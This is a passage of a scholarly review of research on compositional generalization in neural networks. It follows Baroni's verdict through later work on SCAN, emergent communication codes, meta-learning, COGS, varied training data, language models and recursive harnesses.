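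Bastings and colleagues questioned how much a good score on SCAN shows, because a network can get one by translating the command phrase by phrase, without keeping track of what it has already produced. To demonstrate this, they removed the connections that feed the decoder's previous action back into it. The reduced GRU still scored 100% on the random split, and it scored 90.8% on the "turn left" test, compared with 59.1% for the full version.

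They then reversed the task, so networks had to find a command for a given sequence of actions. Four left turns, for example, could be "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice", and a network has to keep track of how it began the command to finish it correctly. On the random split of this reversed task, the full GRU scored 99.8% and the reduced one 51.2%. On the jump split, no network scored above 0.3%.

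A high SCAN score is therefore poor evidence of composition, which is a reason not to read much into the convolutional network's 69.2%. Low scores are more informative, because if a crude strategy can solve much of the task, networks that fail at it have not acquired the rules. Bastings and colleagues' criticism leaves Baroni's negative finding intact, but it also means that a perfect score would not have proved him wrong.

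### Codes that generalize without being compositional

Baroni finds support in a very different experiment. In *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, Andreas (2019) trained 100 pairs of networks to play a communication game. The speaker sees two objects, such as a red circle and a blue triangle, and sends a short string of characters. The listener has to reconstruct both objects from the string, and the pair earns a reward between 0 and 1 depending on how much the listener gets right. In each run, Andreas held out a third of the possible object pairs for testing.

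To measure how compositional a code is, Andreas looks for the best imitation of it that builds every message from parts. The procedure assigns one piece of code to each attribute (*red*, *circle* and so on) and combines the pieces by a fixed formula. If *f*(*x*) is the speaker's message for input *x*, *f̂*(*x*) the imitation's message and δ the distance between two messages, the score for *n* inputs is

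(1/*n*) Σ δ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *f̂*(*xᵢ*)).

A score of 0 means the code is perfectly compositional. Two of the emergent codes scored 4.30 and 2.96, yet their rewards on new object pairs were almost the same, 0.61 and 0.59. Baroni takes this as another case of networks that are productive without being compositional.

The result is weaker than Baroni makes it sound. Rewards of about 0.6 are not impressive, and in both codes the speaker sometimes sent the same message for different objects. Baroni also does not mention two correlations across all 100 pairs. Pairs with more compositional codes lost less reward when the objects were new (r = 0.50), but they also got less reward overall (r = 0.57), largely because many of their codes were useless. By this measure, a speaker that sends the same message whatever it sees has a highly compositional code.

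Later studies found much stronger evidence for his point, as long as the test items were a random sample of all combinations. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020), Chaabouni, Kharitonov, Baroni and colleagues ran a similar game in 141 settings. Only 4 showed a significant correlation between how compositional a code was and how well it generalized. In the setting they examined most closely, some networks got more than 98% of new combinations right with codes that were hardly compositional. Among these codes, one measure of compositionality, which is 1 if each position in a message conveys only one attribute, ranged from 0.02 to 0.72. New listeners did learn compositional codes faster. In *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020), Kharitonov and Baroni reached a similar conclusion with codes they wrote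 by hand.

A test closer to the jump split gave the opposite result. In *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, Auersperger and Pecina (2022) repeated the game but let one value appear in only three training examples, then tested it in all its other combinations. The standard networks scored 0%. Networks with a modified attention mechanism averaged 42%, and none succeeded without a fairly compositional code. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary for this kind of generalization but not sufficient. Their evidence is only suggestive, because they chose designs already known to do well on SCAN, and those designs could have caused both the compositional codes and the success.

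The measures are also in dispute. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) argues that the codes networks invent are compositional, but vary so much that the usual measures fail to detect their compositionality. In its experiments, a code's regularity correlated strongly with generalization early in training, but the correlation disappeared once the code was regular enough to generalize reliably. If that is right, comparing only fully trained networks, as the earlier studies did, would hide the connection.

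### One conclusion from two groups of networks

Baroni's conclusion that modern networks are "extremely proficient at language, while indeed not being compositional" combines results from different networks. The agreement network, which showed grammatical competence, learned from Wikipedia and only had to choose between two verb forms. The SCAN networks, which failed to compose, learned from a tiny artificial language and had to write out whole sequences. None of these studies gave the agreement network a test like SCAN or tested a SCAN network on grammar. Just before discussing SCAN, Baroni writes that there is "no evidence, yet" on whether the agreement network has a system of rules. He connects the two groups only by calling the networks similar.

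The difference in training data could be important, because a network trained on Wikipedia might have acquired rules that the same network would never learn from SCAN. In the communication games of 2020, networks generalized almost perfectly when the objects had many possible attribute values and poorly when they had few, even with the same number of training examples. Baroni and his co-authors warned against drawing conclusions from failures on very small sets of inputs, and cited Baroni's own SCAN paper with Lake as an example. Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues confirmed the point for the jump split in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022) by adding more verbs to the training set.

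The tests also withhold different things from training. A nonsense sentence combines words that the network has seen in many contexts, as does a command in the random split, where networks do well. An agreement test comparable to the jump split would use a noun that the network had seen only in isolation. Without such a test, both sets of results are compatible with a single, less surprising ability, which is to handle new combinations of words only when the network has seen similar ones. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) makes a related criticism of the field, that different studies meant different things by compositionality and that whether networks could learn it was still an open question.

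Lake and Baroni had tried both kinds of test on one network, in a small experiment that the review doesn't discuss. They trained an LSTM to translate short English sentences into French and added many copies of "I am daxy", with the invented translation "je suis daxiste". The network translated ordinary sentences respectably but got only one of eight new sentences with *daxy* right, although it translated all eight of the same sentences correctly with *tired*. Baroni's conclusion requires this combination of results, but Bastings and colleagues didn't find it with a GRU with attention, which got 70.8% of the *daxy* sentences right and 62.5% of the *tired* ones. Neither result is strong evidence, because the test had only eight sentences.

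Translation also provides some evidence for a weaker version of the claim, that a network can be good at a language task without the ability that SCAN measures. In *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021) made a change to a Transformer's design that greatly improved its performance on the jump split. The change made no difference to German–English translation, which had plenty of training data, but it helped with translation between English and Nepali or Sinhala, which had little. This fits Lake and Baroni's suggestion that networks need so much data partly because they don't compose systematically, and that enough data can make up for it.

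## What became of the verdict and the open questions, 2020 to 2026

Baroni closed the review with three open questions. If networks master grammar without systematic rules, they must do so by some other mechanism, and he considered finding it the field's highest priority. He also asked whether more compositional networks, for instance ones built from specialized modules, would learn faster and adapt better without becoming less general. They might also be more robust, since a few shifted letters in a word could cause errors in the networks of 2019. Finally, he hoped that networks would help explain partial productivity, in which a pattern extends to some new cases but not all. English speakers might guess *splang* as the past tense of an invented verb *spling*, by analogy with *sang*, but no rule requires it. Baroni's other examples include word formation, semi-fixed constructions and the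 early stages of language change.

The most direct challenge to his verdict came from his own later work.

### Training a network to compose

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, kept a standard Transformer and changed how they trained it. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), trains the network on a long series of small tasks called episodes. Each episode has its own miniature language, in which strings of invented words stand for rows of coloured circles. A learner might see these examples:

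- dax → red
- wif → green
- lug → blue
- dax fep → red red red
- wif blicket dax → green red green
- dax kiki lug → blue red

Here *fep* triples the colour before it, *blicket* puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, and *kiki* swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. Since *wif* is green, *dax* is red and *lug* is blue, the query "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green. One colour word appears only by itself in the examples but in combinations in the queries, like *jump* in SCAN's jump split.

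The network receives the examples and a query as one long input and writes an answer. Training then adjusts its weights to make the intended answer more probable. The words change meaning from one episode to the next, so remembering that *dax* is red doesn't help. The network can only improve by getting better at working out meanings from examples and combining them. After 100,000 episodes, Lake and Baroni froze the weights and tested the network on a language it had not been trained on.

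Lake and Baroni gave the same test to 25 people, who saw 14 examples and answered 10 queries. The people's answers followed the rules 80.7% of the time, and the network's 82.4%. This match was partly by design, because during training they replaced the correct answer with a human-like mistake in about 20% of cases, a share chosen to match the human results. The kinds of mistakes matched less well. Translating each word as a single colour accounted for 56.3% of the network's errors but 24.4% of people's. When the network always gave its most probable answer, it got everything right, though it came from the most systematic of ten training runs. A Transformer of the same design trained only on the 14 examples got nothing right in any of its ten runs.

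Lake and Baroni also applied MLC to SCAN and to COGS, a benchmark in which a network translates English sentences such as "A balloon was drawn by Emma" into logical formulas. The table gives error rates for the same Transformer with and without MLC.

| Test | Ordinary training | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, jump | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, around-right | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, opposite right | 100% | 0.06% |
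| COGS, new words and word combinations | 6.08% | 0.87% |

To turn SCAN into episodes, they shuffled the meanings of the verbs and of *left* and *right*, so *jump* might mean WALK in one episode and LOOK in the next. This changes the training data as well as how the network learns. The network now trains on "jump twice" many times, with *jump* taking other verbs' meanings, and can learn that *jump* combines like any other verb. At test time, it still has to apply the correct meaning, which it gets from the example "jump → JUMP". That is a real achievement, but the problem is easier than the one the earlier networks failed.

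MLC had a 100% error rate on SCAN tests with answers longer than those in training, and on the three kinds of COGS test that require new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that the method does not automatically handle "unpractised forms of generalization". A new episode has to resemble the training episodes, even if the queries inside it are new. They also say that their training procedure is not a plausible account of how children learn, and that MLC is untested on the full complexity of natural language.

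### What is left of the verdict

After 2023, the design of neural networks alone could not explain the SCAN failures, because the same Transformer fails or succeeds depending on its training. The review's negative finding still holds for the networks it covered, which had ordinary training. Meta-learning for compositionality (MLC) also separates productivity from systematicity, but in the opposite direction from Baroni's argument. The MLC network is much more systematic with familiar structures, but on SCAN and COGS it cannot handle lengths or structures it has not practised.

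Lake and Baroni go further and say they have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn. Their result counts against only one half of the dilemma that Russin and colleagues describe, the claim that networks cannot match human behaviour. The network may still be implementing a symbolic system, since Lake and Baroni studied only its behaviour. A survey, *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), stresses that Fodor and Pylyshyn meant compositionality as a property of mental representations. On that reading, correct answers alone could not establish that a network is compositional.

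Critics have also questioned the network's behaviour. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) found that 179 of the 200 validation episodes used a set of operations that had already occurred together in training, though possibly with different words assigned to them. The network could therefore have memorized the sets and only had to work out which word named which operation. In the three worst of the 200 episodes, it answered 41%, 52% and 54% of queries correctly, and in one of them it confused a word for "twice" with a word for "thrice". Woydt and colleagues seem to have tested the version trained to make human-like mistakes, which would explain some of the errors, but that version was not trained to confuse those two words.

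Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, avoided this problem by testing the version trained only on correct answers. They kept the examples from the human experiment and wrote 100 new queries, trying each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 queries, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. The choice of colour would not affect a learner that used rules. However, on one query that they examined closely, the network was right 62% of the time when the colour word it had seen only in isolation meant green and 16% when that word meant yellow, compared with 46% overall.

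Lake suggested in correspondence that the fixed order of the examples might be the cause. Shuffling them raised accuracy on that query to 64%, but the difference between colours remained. Some of the wrong answers fit another way of grouping the words, so not all of them are failures to compose. With the fixed order, however, about 30% of answers fitted no reading.

Their most damaging result is that the networks struggled to learn rules of lengths missing from their training. Every rule in Lake and Baroni's training produced between two and eight circles, and the network could not learn to repeat a colour once or nine times. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks without any rule of length four, those networks could not reliably learn "repeat four times", although they had practised shorter and longer rules. People did not take these tests, so the comparison with humans is incomplete,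 but it is hard to believe that someone who understands "three times" and "five times" would be stuck on "four times".

### Varied training data

Too little variety in the training data explains the failures on new structures, which is more encouraging than a flaw in the networks' design. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, noticed that COGS has hundreds of nouns but very few kinds of noun phrase. In one of its tests, phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects during training, and the network then has to interpret them as subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned". Moisio and colleagues added other kinds of noun phrase to the training set, but never the tested kind. They trained small Transformers from scratch, 12 times on each version of the data.

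| Training data (each row adds to the one above) | Accuracy on the new structure |
|---|---|
| Original kinds of sentence | 1.7% |
| Subjects like "a dog eating a bone" | 6.2% |
| Objects of the same kind | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The amount of data was not responsible, because the first row already includes 60% more sentences of the old kinds than the original dataset. Adding tenses does not make the noun phrases more varied, and its effect was within the variation between runs. Moisio and colleagues then made 120 versions of SCAN with different numbers of verbs, phrase patterns and clause patterns. Accuracy on an unfamiliar word or structure rose from near zero to between 60% and 90% as the network was trained on more items of the same type. Patel and colleagues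 had already found this effect for verbs, and these results extend it to structures.

All of these experiments test the network alone, without a special training method, so they weaken the case for the 2020 verdict more than MLC does. They also strengthen the suspicion that the SCAN failures reveal little about a network trained on Wikipedia, and they give reason to reinterpret MLC's 100% error rate. According to Moisio and colleagues, the other two structural tests in COGS require variable names that never occur in training, which makes them practically impossible for this type of network however well it composes.

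### Large language models

When Lake and Baroni tried GPT-4 on their invented language in 2023, it got 58% right. Newer studies have trained language models on the old benchmarks instead of only prompting them. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) compares two ways of training the open models Qwen 2.5 (seven billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (eight billion). In ordinary fine-tuning, the model imitates correct answers symbol by symbol. In reinforcement learning, it produces whole answers and receives a reward for good ones. The scores below are for the reward based only on whether the complete answer is right.

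| Test | Llama, imitation | Llama, reward | Qwen, imitation | Qwen, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer answers | 11.9% | 18.5% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |

A more detailed reward, which gave credit for partly correct answers, raised Llama's score on longer answers to 23.4%. These gains are small. The best recurrent networks of 2018 had already done about as well on longer answers and better on "turn left", with a tiny fraction of the parameters and no knowledge of English. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the models little new. It mostly made them more likely to choose correct answers they could already produce. When Fu and Liu let a model try ten times on the longer answers, it scored 23.8% after imitation training and 24.4% after training with the detailed reward.

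Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, tested four families of open models on adjective-noun phrases. In one task, a model had to recognize that a red car is a red vehicle but a small elephant is not a small animal. The larger models were not consistently better. Five of the 12 models scored exactly 33.33 on this task, the score a model would get by always giving the same answer to an evenly balanced set of yes-or-no questions. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, and all were well behind the best systems of late 2026, so their failures don't establish a limit for large language models in general.

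### Systems that split up a task

By 2026 people often used language models inside a harness, a program that decides what text the model reads and what happens to its output. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, November 2026) studied a harness called a Recursive Language Model, which stores a long document outside the model. The model writes code that cuts the document into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model and combines the answers. Even if the whole task is unlike anything in training, each copy gets a short, familiar task.

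Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion parameters on short tasks, with and without a recursive harness, and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. Without the harness, the model often did better on the short tasks, but its improvement carried over poorly to the long ones. With the harness, scores on long tasks rose along with scores on short ones.

On a separate set of eight difficult benchmarks, a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, averaged 30.5 points by itself and 46.1 in the harness, without further training. Training it on synthetic examples of how to divide up a task raised the average to 58.5. But the harness lowered the 30-billion-parameter model's average from 22.6 to 15.3, and training on synthetic tasks then raised it to 25.0.

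This tests a larger system in which ordinary program code does much of the composition, applying the same operation to whatever it is given. It is therefore poor evidence that the network itself composes, but good evidence on Baroni's question about more structured designs. Explicit composition can help a system generalize from short tasks to long ones if the network inside it is good enough to use it. MLC is less favourable on this question because it gains rapid learning from a few examples by narrowing the range of rules it handles.

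### The search for mechanisms

The units that track grammatical number remain the clearest example of what Baroni wanted, a mechanism that explains both successes and mistakes. There is less evidence about how models handle composition. Fu and Liu examined models' wrong answers on two benchmarks for turning questions into database queries. Models trained by imitation tended to produce three-symbol fragments common in the training answers, more than models trained with rewards did. This suggests that, in place of rules, models rely partly on a tendency to repeat familiar pieces of output, which works as long as new cases resemble old ones.

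An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, looked inside the network. If Φ(*e*) is the network's internal state for an expression *e*, they ask how well some learned operation ⋆ can predict the state for a combination of two expressions from the states for its parts. The error is the average distance

*d*(Φ(*e*₁ ∘ *e*₂), Φ(*e*₁) ⋆ Φ(*e*₂)).

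They trained small Transformers on a language similar to SCAN and inserted varying numbers of meaningless words into the commands. Across these networks, the error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on new combinations. Training a network to keep the error low also improved its accuracy (p = 0.023).

If this holds up, generalization in these networks depends on compositional structure after all, and making networks more compositional also makes them more robust to noise, as Baroni thought it might. But An and Du define the state for a phrase such as "jump twice" as the average of the states for its words. A formula that averages the word states could predict the phrase state in any network, so it is unclear how much the measure reveals about composition.

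A network may also contain structure that it does not use. Dhar and colleagues found that a simple classifier could read information about adjective-noun meaning from the internal states of all their models, including those that did badly on the tasks. They did not test whether the models use this information when answering.

### Partial productivity

Baroni expected networks to be most useful where language is least regular. One of Dhar and colleagues' tasks tests such an area, the formation of compound words. A trenchcoat is a kind of coat, but a turncoat is not. The rule that a compound names a kind of whatever its last part names fails for *turncoat*, but without any rule a speaker would have to learn every compound separately. For each noun, Dhar and colleagues chose one expression that follows the pattern and one that only appears to, and asked the models in three different wordings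 whether each is a kind of the thing the noun names.

Accuracy ranged from 45.2% to 95.6%. In all four model families, the larger model did worse than the smaller one. Gemma 2, from Google, fell from 77.0% with two billion parameters to 45.2% with nine billion. CodeLlama, a model specialized in programming, had the best results, which a theory of word formation would not predict.

These results don't support Baroni's expectation. If fuzzy, similarity-based generalization were the networks' strength, they should easily identify where a pattern stops applying, and the results should not vary so much between similar models. The test also doesn't show how far a model would extend the pattern to a compound it had never seen, because *turncoat* is an established word whose meaning the model may have memorized.

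An experiment on a semi-fixed construction comes closer to that. English allows "a beautiful five days", although *a* normally doesn't go with a plural. According to Moisio and colleagues, Misra and Mahowald reported in 2024 that language models can generalize to this construction even when it is missing from their training text, with help from related phrases such as "the beautiful five days". Baroni had this kind of generalization in mind, in which a new form gains support from its resemblance to familiar ones. He also wanted precise predictions about where such patterns come from and how far they extend. To test such predictions, researchers would have to vary the related phrases and compare the models' preferences with speakers'.
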